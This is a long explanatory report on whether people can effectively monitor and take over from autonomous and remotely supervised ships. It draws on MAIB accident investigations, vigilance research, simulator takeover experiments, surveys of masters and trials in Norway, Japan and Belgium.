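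A crew that turns off the alarm is also unlikely to be caught. The voyage data recorder, the ship's black box, often does not log whether the alarm is on, and auditors mostly come aboard in port. On the BBC Marmara, they had to rely on asking the crew. MAIB prefers an alarm that resets automatically when the officer moves or uses the equipment, since this removes both the nuisance and the excuse for leaving the key on the bridge. Crews would probably leave more alarms on, but a silent alarm would be weaker evidence that the officer is watching, because the officer would have to do less to keep it silent.

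### Why monitoring fails

A sober, rested officer also gets worse at noticing things as a watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it occurs on quiet tasks where the thing to look for is rare. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s, in research prompted by the lapses of wartime radar operators. His subjects watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and reported the occasional double step. After the first half-hour, they missed noticeably more double steps.

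Drawing on a 2017 textbook by Lee, Wickens and colleagues, MAIB says attention can start to decline after as little as five minutes and very likely does after 20. A navigational watch lasted four hours on the BBC Marmara and up to seven on the Kairit.

MAIB discussed the effect because of what happened at the Stornoway coastguard station, which was monitoring the BBC Marmara from shore. An officer there could spend three hours or more watching ship traffic on a screen, though 20 to 40 minutes at a time would have been ideal. At 02:37 the ship entered an alert zone around a known hazard and set off an alarm. The officer acknowledged it, saw that the ship was converging with its recommended route, and went back to helping a colleague with a rescue in another district. Traffic off Stornoway was light and merchant ships normally followed the route, so the officer had little reason to expect trouble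 from this ship.

The coastguard officer was awake and busy with more pressing work. Boredom often leads people to stop trying to concentrate and turn to something else, such as a phone, a conversation or a colleague's emergency. The vigilance decrement, by contrast, affects people who are still trying. Fatigue makes both boredom and the vigilance decrement worse. The drive to sleep is strongest between about three and five in the morning, which is when the BBC Marmara went aground.

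Experiments with clock faces probably exaggerate how fast attention fades on a busy coastal passage, because the officer on a normal watch also checks the position, answers the radio and alters course for other ships. These tasks break up the monotony and give the officer a reason to look outside, but automation takes them over.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate as much as they can, often because they think people are unreliable, and then leave a person to watch for rare failures, a task people do badly. Bainbridge cited the vigilance research as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can do the watching, but someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working.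 Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

If she is right, a better navigation system makes the officer worse at keeping watch. Suppose a system misses one hazard in 1,000, and an alert officer catches nine out of ten of those misses. One hazard in 10,000 gets past both. Now suppose a new system misses only one in 10,000, but the officer has so little to do that he catches just one miss in ten. Then 0.9 hazards in 10,000 get past both, almost the same as before. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how steeply an officer's performance would fall, but they show that an owner can't add a watchkeeper to a reliable system and assume that each will perform as well as it did separately. In this example, the new system with nobody watching it would be just as safe as the old one with an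 alert officer, so a poor human monitor doesn't make automation a bad idea.

In July 2025, the UK's chief inspector of marine accidents, Captain Andrew Moll, reached a conclusion close to Bainbridge's. He wrote in MAIB's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that significant collisions and groundings of merchant ships showed no sign of falling. Recent cases, including the Solong, had convinced him that the industry must "radically rethink" what it asks of the people on watch. In his view, people are poor monitors and find other ways to occupy themselves when they have too little to do. He added that they can be reluctant to use the functions that would warn them, as an earlier British and Danish study of electronic charts had found.

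Moll did not propose a new arrangement, and promised only that MAIB would look into the matter further. His diagnosis would equally support taking people off the bridge or giving them more to do there. One of his examples, the collision between the Verity and the Polesie that killed five people in the German Bight in October 2023, turned out to fit the diagnosis less well than the others. MAIB's *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity* (2026) found that the watchkeepers on both ships had been willing to pass too close, and that they acted neither early nor decisively. Poor judgement seems to have mattered more there than an absent watch, and giving the watchkeepers more to do would not necessarily have improved it.

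### What accident reports cannot show

MAIB recorded 1,515 casualties and incidents in 2024 and started 15 investigations, about one for every hundred. It had begun the year with a backlog of 41 and had become more selective about new cases. So the reports cover a small share of failures, chosen partly according to how busy the investigators are. They show that nominal presence happens, even under experienced masters and on ships with more than the minimum crew, but not how often.

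The 20 cases out of 81 also don't measure how dangerous it is to sail without a lookout or a watch alarm, because that depends on how many ordinary watches go without them. If 5 per cent do, those watches are about six times as likely as the rest to end in an accident that MAIB investigates. If 25 per cent do, they are no more likely to. Nobody can say which figure is closer, partly because crews falsify the records that would show it.

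Many lapses leave no accident to investigate. In March 2022 the master of the Emma Janneke, which had the same managers as the BBC Marmara, fell asleep on watch in the Dover Strait, one of the world's busiest waterways. He slept for at least an hour and a half. The ship left its traffic lane, crossed a sandbank and passed about a third of a mile from a lightship without hitting anything. There is a record of the lapse because a coastguard officer was watching the ship and calling it. If the master had slept as long in mid-ocean, there would probably be no record.

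Defenders of crewed bridges can point out that the same selection hides the crews' successes. An officer who sees a fishing boat and turns has nothing to report. If this happens on most coastal watches, a few dozen reports about sleeping officers are very weak evidence of how useful a watch is. The Kairit case is itself partly a success for having people aboard. The controllers ashore knew the ship was in danger but could only keep calling, whereas the master corrected the problem within moments of reaching the bridge. But nothing had alerted him, and he came only because his watch was due.

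No one knows how many accidents crews prevent in this way. The reply is plausible, but MAIB's figures can't test it because they count only things that went wrong. Even a reliable total from conventional ships would not apply to autonomous ones. An ordinary autopilot holds its heading whatever is in front of it, so the officer gets credit for every turn to avoid another vessel. A system that avoids traffic by itself would make most of those turns, and it ought to avoid a 183-metre tanker that has been on the radar for 37 minutes. On such a ship, the officer should get credit only for avoiding what the system would have missed, such as a wooden boat with one dim light.

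Voyage recordings can be used to count both lapses and successes. MAIB suggested in its BBC Marmara report that companies audit them periodically to see how crews actually use lookouts and watch alarms. Airlines already do something similar by putting trained observers on routine flights. A shipping company could sample ordinary watches at random and note whether a lookout was present, whether the alarm was on, and how early the officer reacted to each vessel that required action. On a ship with autonomous navigation, it could also count the hazards that the officer noticed before the system did. The experience-building phase of the MASS Code would be a good time to start, since a government could make these counts a condition of letting the ship sail.

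## Taking over in time

An officer who notices a hazard before the navigation system detects it still needs time and information to respond, as well as skills the officer may not have used for weeks. An alert officer can lack any of these.

### From noticing to turning

A handover and a takeover both end with a person steering the ship, but the person has different work to do on the way.

| Step | Handover | Takeover |
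|---|---|---|
| Notice | The system raises an alert and the person notices it | The person spots the danger unprompted |
| Understand | The person finds out what the alert is about and what else is going on | The person works out what the danger is and whether the system has detected it |
| Decide | The person chooses a manoeuvre | The person decides whether to overrule the system, then chooses a manoeuvre |
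| Act | The person switches to manual control and steers | The same |
| Ship responds | The ship begins to turn or slow down | The same |

Deciding when to overrule the system is hard. Suppose an officer sees a fishing boat two miles ahead. A system that avoids traffic by itself will usually turn for the boat, perhaps at one mile, and an officer who always takes control before then gets no benefit from it. Waiting to see whether it turns is therefore reasonable, but if the system has discarded the boat's echo, waiting uses up half the distance. Until the ship fails to turn, the officer can't tell whether the system has discarded the echo unless the display shows which vessels it is tracking and what it plans to do.

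A handover removes this doubt, but the person may be thinking about something else when the alert comes. The alert may also describe a sensor fault, leaving the person to find out what the sensor was missing. Someone ashore has less information because remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board, as Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*.

### An experiment with a canal ferry

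The most detailed evidence on how these steps go wrong comes from a simulator at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, asked 32 people to supervise autonomous vessels and intervene when something went wrong. Each person did one handover and then one takeover. The researchers varied five things in combination, a method known as a factorial design, and assigned the combinations at random:

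- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer
- whether they had monitored passively for 5 minutes or 30
- whether they supervised one vessel or three
- whether they had 20 seconds to act or 60
- whether they had a decision support system

Participants performed worse when they monitored three vessels, when they had 20 seconds to take over, and when they had no decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers performed better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

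*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for avoiding collisions. Its data come from a larger experiment in the same laboratory, also with 16 navigators and 16 gamers, so the two papers almost certainly cover the same participants and should not count as independent confirmation.

The simulated vessel was the milliAmpere2, a real 8.4-metre passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal. In the simulation it travelled at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The ferry could not deal with two boats, so the second would hit it unless the participant switched to manual control and steered clear with a joystick.

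Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as timely if the participant switched to manual control before the collision. The table gives the share of participants who did.

| Time available | Did the system ask for a takeover? | One ferry, light traffic | Three ferries, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Yes | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | No | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | Yes | 100% | 100% |
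| 60 seconds | No | 100% | 100% |

Nobody with 20 seconds, three ferries and no warning took over in time. Easing any one of those three conditions raised the success rate to at least 75 per cent. Each percentage comes from a handful of attempts, so the 0 and the 100s are much less certain than they look. Participants with three ferries also had 15 other boats to follow, against fewer than ten for those with one, so the experiment can't show how much harm came from the extra ferries alone. This limitation matters to the Norwegian company Massterly, which began a trial with three vessels per operator in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*.

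Averaged over the other conditions, 62.5 per cent of participants took over in time with 20 seconds available, and everyone did with 60. But a takeover counted as timely even if the participant pressed the button for manual control before working out what was happening. Cheng and colleagues therefore called a takeover adequate only if it was timely and, at the moment of the switch, each of the two other boats was still further away than the combined length of that boat and the ferry, about 15 metres. In their statistical model, the probability of an adequate takeover was 0.20 with 20 seconds and 0.69 with 60, so even with a full minute, a boat would already be too close in about three takeovers in ten.

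With 20 seconds until collision, the second boat started about 51 metres away. To take control while it was still more than 15 metres away, a participant had to notice, understand and decide within about 14 seconds. In ten sessions the boats collided before the participant took over, and in three more they collided afterwards. A company that reports only how fast its operators reach the switch would count the last three as successes.

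The navigators' and gamers' takeover times were practically indistinguishable, although 11 of the 16 navigators held a licence to serve on ships of any size. The task was to move a small, slow ferry with a joystick, which gave the navigators little chance to use what they knew about how a loaded ship turns in wind or how a fishing crew is likely to behave. The result therefore doesn't show that remote operators can do without seafaring experience. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later experiments test different kinds of experience separately, such as knowledge of traffic and familiarity with the equipment.

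### Half an hour of waiting

Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in takeover time between participants who had waited 30 minutes and those who had waited five. If waiting had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one they saw would still occur about 16 per cent of the time. The small effect of monitoring time is hard to reconcile with the argument that boredom makes people poor monitors. If Bainbridge's half-hour limit holds, the participants who waited 30 minutes should have been clearly slower.

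Monitoring time had a significant effect on how participants steered afterwards, but not in the expected direction. Among those who took control before a collision, the ones who had waited longer more often kept both boats at a safe distance. With 20 seconds available, half of the longer-waiting group did so, compared with none of those who had waited five minutes. With 60 seconds, a third of the longer-waiting group did, compared with a quarter of the others. The groups are far too small to show that boredom helps, but the results don't support the idea that it does serious harm.

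The experiment might understate the problem for several reasons. Half an hour is only an eighth of a four-hour watch, and with 32 participants a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. Most importantly, the researchers required participants to keep monitoring the screens, and their analysis assumed that they did. The experiment therefore could not test what happens when someone stops keeping a lookout, as the judge thought the Solong's master had probably done well before the collision.

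The result is therefore evidence against one version of the boredom argument, that people who are still looking become much slower to act within half an hour. It does not show whether bored people stop looking, and the accident reports are better evidence on that question. If bored people do stop looking, a company would do more good by finding out whether its officers look up at all than by trying to speed up the reactions of those who do.

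### Twenty seconds or three minutes

Other estimates of takeover time differ by a factor of about nine. Shyshova and colleagues (2024) reported first experimental results suggesting that takeovers on highly automated inland vessels can take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues cite this result in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) as a reason to give operators more time. Shyshova's result fits the canal experiment, where 20 seconds was enough for some people but not others.

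Ship's masters give much longer times. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, published by Wróbel, Formela and colleagues in September 2025, reports a survey of 47 masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. The researchers reasoned that, to a master, a ship that sails without the master's involvement until something goes wrong is rather like an autonomous one. The masters said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions.

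The survey also asked about two particular occasions.

| Call to the bridge | Average time the master needed | Average time available |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 min | 10.3 min |
| Most stressful | 3.1 min | 8.1 min |

The masters' estimate of about three minutes doesn't show that people need that long where the ferry experiment gave them 20 seconds, because the two times cover different intervals. The simulator logs ran from the appearance of the hazard to the press of a button, and the participants were already at their desks. The masters counted from the call until they felt ready to decide, and most of them would have had to walk or run to the bridge first. They were also working from memory. They gave almost the same time for an average emergency as for their most stressful one, which Wróbel and colleagues take to mean that masters respond to every emergency call in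 the same way. It could equally mean that the masters didn't remember how long they took and guessed.

On average, the masters had more than twice as long as they needed, but telling whether anyone was late would require comparing the two times for each call. Nine of the 47 said they needed five minutes in an emergency. The longest time anyone gave was ten minutes, which is more than the average time available on the most stressful occasions. More experienced masters didn't report shorter times. Threats of collision were the most common reason for the most stressful calls, even though masters deal with other ships throughout their careers. The researchers suspect that junior officers had called too late.

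Both studies can help a government judge whether operators have what the MASS Code calls "ample time". The canal experiment shows how to measure it, by starting the clock when the hazard appears, with or without an alert, and recording how much room is left when the person acts. The survey shows why the test should report the slowest operators' times as well as the average. A company could run this test in a simulator before its ship sails.

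### What the ship covers in the meantime

At 16 knots, roughly the Solong's speed, a ship covers about 165 metres in 20 seconds and 494 metres in 60. It then needs more distance to turn or stop. Under international standards, a new ship of 100 metres or more should turn through 90 degrees at full rudder before it has advanced 4.5 times its own length. With its engine full astern, it should normally stop within 15 lengths.

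| At 16 knots | 120-metre ship | 300-metre ship |
|---|---|---|
| Covered if the person takes 20 seconds | 165 m | 165 m |
| Covered if the person takes 60 seconds | 494 m | 494 m |
| Covered if the person takes 3 minutes | 1,482 m | 1,482 m |
| Further advance in a 90-degree turn, at most | 540 m | 1,350 m |
| Further distance to stop, at most | 1,800 m | 4,500 m |

If the person on the smaller ship takes a minute to act, the ship may travel more than half a nautical mile before turning 90 degrees. These figures are cautious, because many ships turn more tightly than the standards require and avoiding a small boat takes much less than a 90-degree turn. Stopping is rarely quicker than turning. The 120-metre ship may need a mile to stop even if the person acts instantly.

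The distances also show why the times from the canal don't apply directly to a large ship. The experiment measured the time available before a collision. On an 8.4-metre ferry, a person can spend most of that time thinking, because the ferry reacts quickly. On a container ship, a stationary boat 20 seconds away is 165 metres ahead, and even the best officer is unlikely to avoid hitting it. The time to decide on such a ship ends earlier, at the last moment when a turn would still prevent the collision.

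The officer who looked up at 02:40 and saw the fishing boat had 80 seconds, or about 617 metres at 15 knots. If the officer needs 60 seconds to understand, decide and put the helm over, the ship has 154 metres left, little more than its own length, and will probably hit the boat. If the officer needs 20 seconds, the ship has 463 metres left, almost four times its length, and a hard turn should clear the boat. An officer with a helmsman ready might manage 20 seconds. An officer will probably need longer if he is alone, has to change to hand steering and must check for other vessels on the side he means to turn towards.

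### Practice that automation takes away

Taking over also depends on skills that automation gives people fewer chances to use. Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose skills they don't practise, yet need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong. If an officer now alters course for other traffic 1,000 times a year, and a new system handles 99 per cent of those cases, the officer is left with ten, less than one a month. Those ten are also likely to be the hardest, with confusing radar echoes or vessels that ignore the rules. The figures are invented, but any system that handles the easy cases first will have this effect.

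None of the takeover experiments tests for skill loss, which would require following the same officers for months or years as they steered less and less. But Alsos, one of the researchers behind the canal experiment, warns that operators' skills deteriorate if they do not regularly practise manual control. His warning appears in *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, an article published in April 2026 by the Norwegian industry network Ocean Autonomy Cluster.

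A Norwegian ferry contract could make it expensive to practise manual control. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration planned to introduce automated ferries, monitored from shore, between Lavik and Oppedal from autumn 2026. From 2027, at least 10 per cent of departures, and five days in a row, must run without human intervention. By 2034, the requirement rises to 80 per cent of departures and 20 days in a row. The ferry company must log every manual override, and missing the targets could cost it up to 240 million kroner.

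Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a doctoral researcher in safety management at the same university, expects crews to act when the danger is obvious. He worries about uncertain cases, in which a captain only senses that something is wrong and knows that an override will count against the company. Doubt about whether to overrule the system already delays the captain, and a penalty is a reason to wait a little longer, so a captain aboard with full legal authority and a working override could still hesitate.

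The administration has a reasonable case for setting some target. Without one, crews might go on steering by hand out of habit, and the public would pay for automation that nobody uses. The 2034 target also leaves one departure in five for manual practice, though a captain could still go 20 days in a row without any. A better contract would distinguish handovers from takeovers. It could fairly penalise frequent handovers, which show that the system keeps reaching its limits. A takeover shows that a person had doubts, and the company should be able to log it and learn from it without a penalty. Planned practice should not count against the target.

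### Ways to gain time

An earlier alert is the most obvious remedy, and the canal experiment gives it some support. With 20 seconds available, a request to take over raised the share of timely takeovers from 75 to 100 per cent with one ferry, and from none to 75 per cent with three. Hornig (2024), in *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels*, proposes warning people in stages as a problem develops. But the further ahead a system predicts, the more often it will be wrong, and crews who get many false alarms may start ignoring them or switching them off, as they do with watch alarms.

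The content of the alert also matters. In their most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 masters found the junior officer's handover fully effective, but only 18 thought the same of the bridge equipment's messages and alarms, and 11 found them ineffective. Wróbel and colleagues point out that a person taking over from an autonomous ship would at first have only the automation to rely on. A junior officer can add, for example, that another ship has been behaving oddly for ten minutes, and the master can ask questions. Designers could reproduce part of this by having the system report what it has detected, what remains uncertain and what it was about to do.

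Decision support also helps the person choose what to do. Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse without it. But it may rely on the same sensors and software as the navigation system. If that system has filtered out a fishing boat as noise, decision support based on the same data will recommend holding course, and the officer will have to overrule both. A display that showed the officer the weak echoes the system had filtered out would help more in a takeover.

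Regular practice, aboard or in a simulator, is the direct remedy for skill loss. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that remote operators not just complete a course but prove their competence in simulated emergencies with failing sensors, delayed communications and several vessels to supervise. This is sensible, but there is still no evidence that such training shortens takeovers on real ships. Drills are also limited because people in a simulator know that something is about to happen.

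The remaining option is to have the vessel do something safe while the person catches up. Christensen and colleagues built a system that does this with a vision-language model, a type of AI that can interpret images and describe them in words. When a separate monitor finds that the camera view is unusual, the model either picks one cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths already checked to be on open water or keeps the boat where it is. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time. Such a model is useful because it can recognise what a scene means, for example that a certain flag indicates divers in the water, whereas ordinary collision avoidance mainly calculates positions and speeds.

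The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. Models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. The system chose better manoeuvres than simple rules based only on geometry, and it kept the boat further from fires. The whole sequence, from the alert to the operator taking control, worked in a run on the water, but one run is little evidence of how often it would fail.

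A harbour is also a favourable place to try this, because a small boat can hold its position while someone ashore works out what is happening. A container ship at 16 knots covers 82 metres while a model takes ten seconds to respond, and it may need a mile to stop. Once stopped, it could be in the way of other ships. A fallback state on a large vessel will gain useful time only if it begins early, by slowing the ship before it enters busy water or when visibility drops.

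Fallback manoeuvres, like alerts, begin only when something detects a problem. The monitor that Christensen and colleagues used checks for unfamiliar scenes, so it does not depend on the navigation system detecting its own mistake. If reliable, such a monitor could turn some takeovers into handovers by giving people a warning they would otherwise lack. The evidence for it so far comes from a few examples, and a single dim light on dark water may not look unusual enough to trigger it.

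## Supervising a ship from shore

A supervisor ashore can work among colleagues and go home after a shift, but knows the ship only through sensors and a data link. Companies in Norway, Japan, Belgium and Germany have tried supervising working vessels from shore. Most of the cargo and passenger ships involved still carry a crew, so the trials have mainly tested shore centres that work alongside people on board.

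### Steering, supervising and answering calls

Companies use the term "remote operation" for very different jobs. In remote control, a person ashore steers the ship continuously. In remote supervision, software or a crew aboard runs the ship while a person ashore monitors it and can step in. In on-call support, the person ashore may be doing something else until the crew asks for help or the ship sends an alert.

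| Service or trial | What people ashore do | People aboard? |
|---|---|---|
| Inland barges, Belgium and Germany | Remote control | Yes |
| Reach Remote survey vessels, Norway and Australia | Mostly remote control | No |
| Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese, Norway | Remote supervision of the machinery | Yes, including on the bridge |
| MEGURI2040 ships, Japan | Remote supervision and on-call support | Yes |

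Remote control moves a job ashore but doesn't eliminate it, since one person can steer only one ship at a time. The Belgian company Seafar steers barges remotely. Its centre in Duisburg opened in February 2024, according to Marine Link's *Germany Opens Remote-Controlled Center for Inland Shipping* (2024). WorldCargo News reports that the centre has three desks for skippers and one for a traffic controller, who watches vessel movements in the background. Some of the saving comes from idle time, when captains can change desks instead of travelling to the next ship, according to Bureau Veritas (2024), a classification society that approved Seafar's communication system in principle.

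Supervision and on-call support could save much more, because one person might look after several ships. They also depend more on the ship being able to manage by itself.

### Why the crews are still aboard

Yara Birkeland is an electric container ship that carries fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory in Porsgrunn to the Norwegian port of Brevik. It was supposed to switch to remote operation in 2019 and sail fully autonomously from 2020, according to gCaptain's *World's First Zero Emission Fully Autonomous Ship Planned for 2020*. The ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. Yara, the fertiliser company, kept three people aboard afterwards, citing "regulatory issues". Kongsberg, which developed the ship's technology, likewise points to a law requiring people on the bridge. Robot arms moor the ship, so mooring is not the obvious obstacle to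 removing the crew.

The crew has shrunk from five, one post at a time. In 2024 DNV approved in principle a plan to move the chief engineer ashore for Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese, the last two being electric vessels owned by the grocery company ASKO. According to Kongsberg, the engineer can control the power system, ballast water and deck machinery of all three ships from a desk. Massterly, which runs the shore centre, got approval for one ship in July 2025 and for two per operator that October, then began its three-ship trial in February 2026.

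The three-ship trial is evidence only about engineering, because people on each bridge still kept the navigational watch. The technician who worked the first three-ship shift told Workboat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work". Massterly's partners plan to move that crew ashore too.

By June 2026 all three ships were sailing without a chief engineer aboard, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer*. Marit still had two people aboard, who could take control while the ship awaited final approval. The navigator is due to move ashore next, followed by the captain, but neither appears to have done so by early December.

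Companies that sell autonomous ship technology have an interest in blaming regulation for keeping navigators aboard. SINTEF, a research institute that works with Kongsberg on autonomous ships, describes both the technology and the rules as immature. If a regulator keeps the navigator aboard because nobody has shown that a navigator can keep watch effectively from shore, the obstacle is partly technical.

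On the barges, too, the rules kept people aboard. Bulk Distributor reports that earlier tests in the Netherlands and Germany required a full crew even while someone ashore was steering. Flanders has since given the German company HGK Shipping a one-year permit to sail the Walcheren, which carries hazardous goods, with one shipmaster and one sailor instead of two shipmasters. The permit covers waterways east of Antwerp, according to Transport Journal (2026). Reducing the crew is central to what Seafar sells, and *Beyond Technology Scaling remote operations* (Kia, 2026) presents it as an answer to the shortage of boatmen. But even the Flemish permit keeps two people on the vessel and replaces one qualified person aboard with a qualified person ashore.

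### Japan's unmanned bridge

Japan's MEGURI2040 programme kept people aboard partly by design. The Nippon Foundation, a charity that pays for most of the programme, wants half the country's coastal fleet to navigate autonomously by 2040. After trials with six ships in early 2022, the programme's second stage involved fitting out four more for ordinary commercial service: the island ferry Olympia Dream Seto, the container ships Genbu and Mikage, and the vehicle and cargo carrier Hokuren Maru No. 2. All four had passed the transport ministry's inspection by 25 March 2026, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026).

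The programme calls the ships "Level 4", a term borrowed from self-driving cars, which means that they can navigate without human intervention in certain areas and conditions. According to NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026), the inspection allowed the ferry to sail without the system's developers aboard, but not without its crew. Satoru Kuwahara, the project's director, describes the aim as an unmanned bridge on a ship that still has people aboard, who step in when traffic is heavy or the system becomes unstable. The foundation first asked for completely unmanned ships, which Kuwahara thinks are technically possible but hard to introduce under current rules.

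Some of the lookout's work would remain even if the bridge were unmanned. MLIT's *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison of four ships from before Genbu was finished, lists what each navigation system was designed to do. On all four ships, people had to recognise sound signals and radio messages, including distress calls, and identify other vessels' lights. On the ferry, people did all the visual lookout because the system had no camera input. If this division of work still holds, a person has to watch for a fishing boat with one dim light, either from the bridge or on a screen.

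The DFFAS+ Consortium (2022), which built much of the technology, acknowledged that a ship reaches Level 4 through both its system and the way people operate it, whereas a car does so through its system alone. It defined five statuses, from full autonomy to manual steering, that differ in how much human attention they require. In one of the middle statuses, the person only has to think about the system from time to time, while in another they must follow the surroundings constantly. These statuses describe the ship better than a single level would, but they work only if the person knows which one applies and has time to adjust when it changes.

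Two shore centres support the ships, one at an electronics company in Nishinomiya and the other in a trailer that can be moved to safety after a disaster. In the trailer, a navigator follows and supports the ship's route and an engineer monitors its engines, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First “Mobile Fleet Operation Center” Completed to Provide Remote Navigational Support* (2025). The centres first supported several ships at once in early 2026. In August, The Nippon Foundation (2026) described all four ships as in commercial service with support from both centres. However, the transport ministry aims to have conditions ready for full commercial use by around 2030.

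### Vessels with nobody aboard

The Norwegian company Reach Subsea operates 24-metre vessels, called Reach Remote, with no one aboard. They inspect the seabed and underwater equipment, so they carry no cargo or passengers. Reach Remote 1 worked in the North Sea in 2025, at first with a support vessel nearby. The Norwegian Maritime Authority required extensive reports and risk assessments before it let the company drop the support vessel later that year. Reach Remote 2 began work off Australia in December 2025 and has since completed a 26-day operation, according to Kongsberg, which designed the vessels.

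These operations show that a small vessel can do useful work for weeks with nobody aboard, but not that one person can oversee a fleet. According to SINTEF, they need 75 per cent fewer crew than the larger ships that used to do this work, so a quarter of the jobs remain.

Accidents on uncrewed vessels are harder to find out about than successful trials. The *Annual Digest of Reports and Insight Articles* from CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, describes two incidents among the reports CHIRP published in 2025. In one, an uncrewed vessel and its support vessel left a fuelling jetty just as many yachts were entering the harbour, and neither could manoeuvre safely. Because the support vessel had the same difficulty, the near miss is better evidence about crowded harbours than about remote operation.

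In the other incident, the vessel capsized on its way home. The marine team had warned that the weather was getting worse, but the company extended the mission for commercial reasons. CHIRP asks whether the decision-makers accepted a higher risk because nobody was aboard. The question is fair, because a master at sea shares the danger and so has more reason to insist on turning back than an operator ashore, who is safe even if overruled. But companies also put pressure on crewed ships, and a capsize there can kill people.

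The capsize shows that an operator ashore can understand a danger and still lack the authority to act on it, but two confidential reports are not enough to establish an accident rate.

### What a shore operator misses and gains

A crew aboard notices things that no instrument reports. For *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, Man and Persson (2026) visited Nordic ferries and shore centres and drew on the experience of 44 maritime professionals. Engineers said they recognised developing faults from odd sounds or smells, such as the smell of burning insulation, before any reading was high enough to set off an alarm. Navigators feel the ship's motion and judge another vessel's course by watching the angle at which they see it.

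Operators ashore get this information only from sensors. One centre had up to 13 screens at a single workstation. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. An engineer aboard can check in person whether something is burning, while an operator ashore has to use other sensors to decide whether to trust the alarm, or ask someone aboard to look.

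These are professionals' experiences and opinions, and Man and Persson work for ABB, which supplies equipment to ships. The study doesn't measure how often a smell or a vibration prevents an accident. The loss is probably greater for engineers than for navigators, who already rely heavily on radar and electronic charts.

Designers can restore some of what an operator ashore is missing. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation with a 225-degree panoramic display, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology refined it over seven rounds of design and tested it on a small ferry. They found that these features made operators more aware of the ferry's situation and reduced their mental load. But the researchers were testing their own design on a small vessel, and images, sound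 and touch cannot convey the smell of burning insulation. Sending more sensory information ashore also takes more data, which makes the operator more dependent on a good connection.

Supervision from shore could also have practical benefits. A shore centre can send a tired operator home and call in another, which the small crew of the Kairit could not do. Reach Subsea wants to pass control between centres around the world so that whoever is in charge is always working in daytime. An engineer ashore can also spot a fault on one ship that has already appeared on another.

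Colleagues can help an operator or, as at the Stornoway coastguard station, draw them away from the screen. Shore centres will improve attention only if managers use the larger pool of staff to shorten watches and keep the people on duty free from other work. Boredom could be worse than on a ship, since an operator ashore cannot step outside to check the weather or do a round of the deck. The ship trials have produced no published figures on how rested or attentive their shore operators were.

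### When the link is slow or fails

Latency is the delay between an event on the ship and the operator seeing it, or between the operator's command and the ship receiving it. A ship making 15 knots moves nearly eight metres a second. A one-second delay adds little to the time a person needs to take over in open water, but it matters a great deal close to a quay or in a lock. An operator who corrects the steering and sees no effect may correct it again, and then both corrections take effect. Specialists in remote pilotage told Man and Persson that delays above about one second might be unacceptable in urgent manoeuvres.

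When the link fails completely, the operator cannot oversee the ship. Man and Persson saw a connection drop during one of their visits, and seagulls nesting on Reach Remote 1's satellite antennas interrupted its link. A link that works 99 per cent of the time is down an average of 14 minutes a day. That downtime could be disastrous if it came all at once in a busy strait, though it might do little harm if it were split into a hundred short gaps in open water.

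What happens next depends on who was steering. If a crew was steering and the shore centre only gave advice, the crew carries on without it. If software was steering, it can continue, but nobody ashore can correct it. A barge under remote control loses its helmsman, so someone aboard has to reach the wheel or the barge has to control itself. The research institute MARIN studied remote-controlled barges for the Dutch government, assuming that the wheelhouse was unattended. Ship's masters estimated that in an emergency a master would need three minutes to get there and understand the situation. A barge moving at 10 kilometres an hour would travel 500 metres in that time.

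With nobody aboard, the software needs a plan for when the link fails or the operator doesn't answer. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, proposes a display that shows the operator the ship's planned manoeuvre and counts down to its start. If the operator approves or does nothing, the ship carries out the manoeuvre. In his view, automation should never stop controlling the ship and leave it to an unprepared person. This is a sensible way to manage a handover, but it doesn't help an operator who decides to take control.

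Choosing a safe manoeuvre in advance is also difficult. Porathe cites the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost power in a storm off Norway in March 2019 with 1,373 people aboard. According to his reconstruction, written before the final accident report, the generators shut down automatically when their oil ran low. This protected the engines but left the ship drifting towards rocks. A similar problem arises when a ship loses its link to shore, because stopping may be safest in open water but dangerous in a strong current or a shipping lane.

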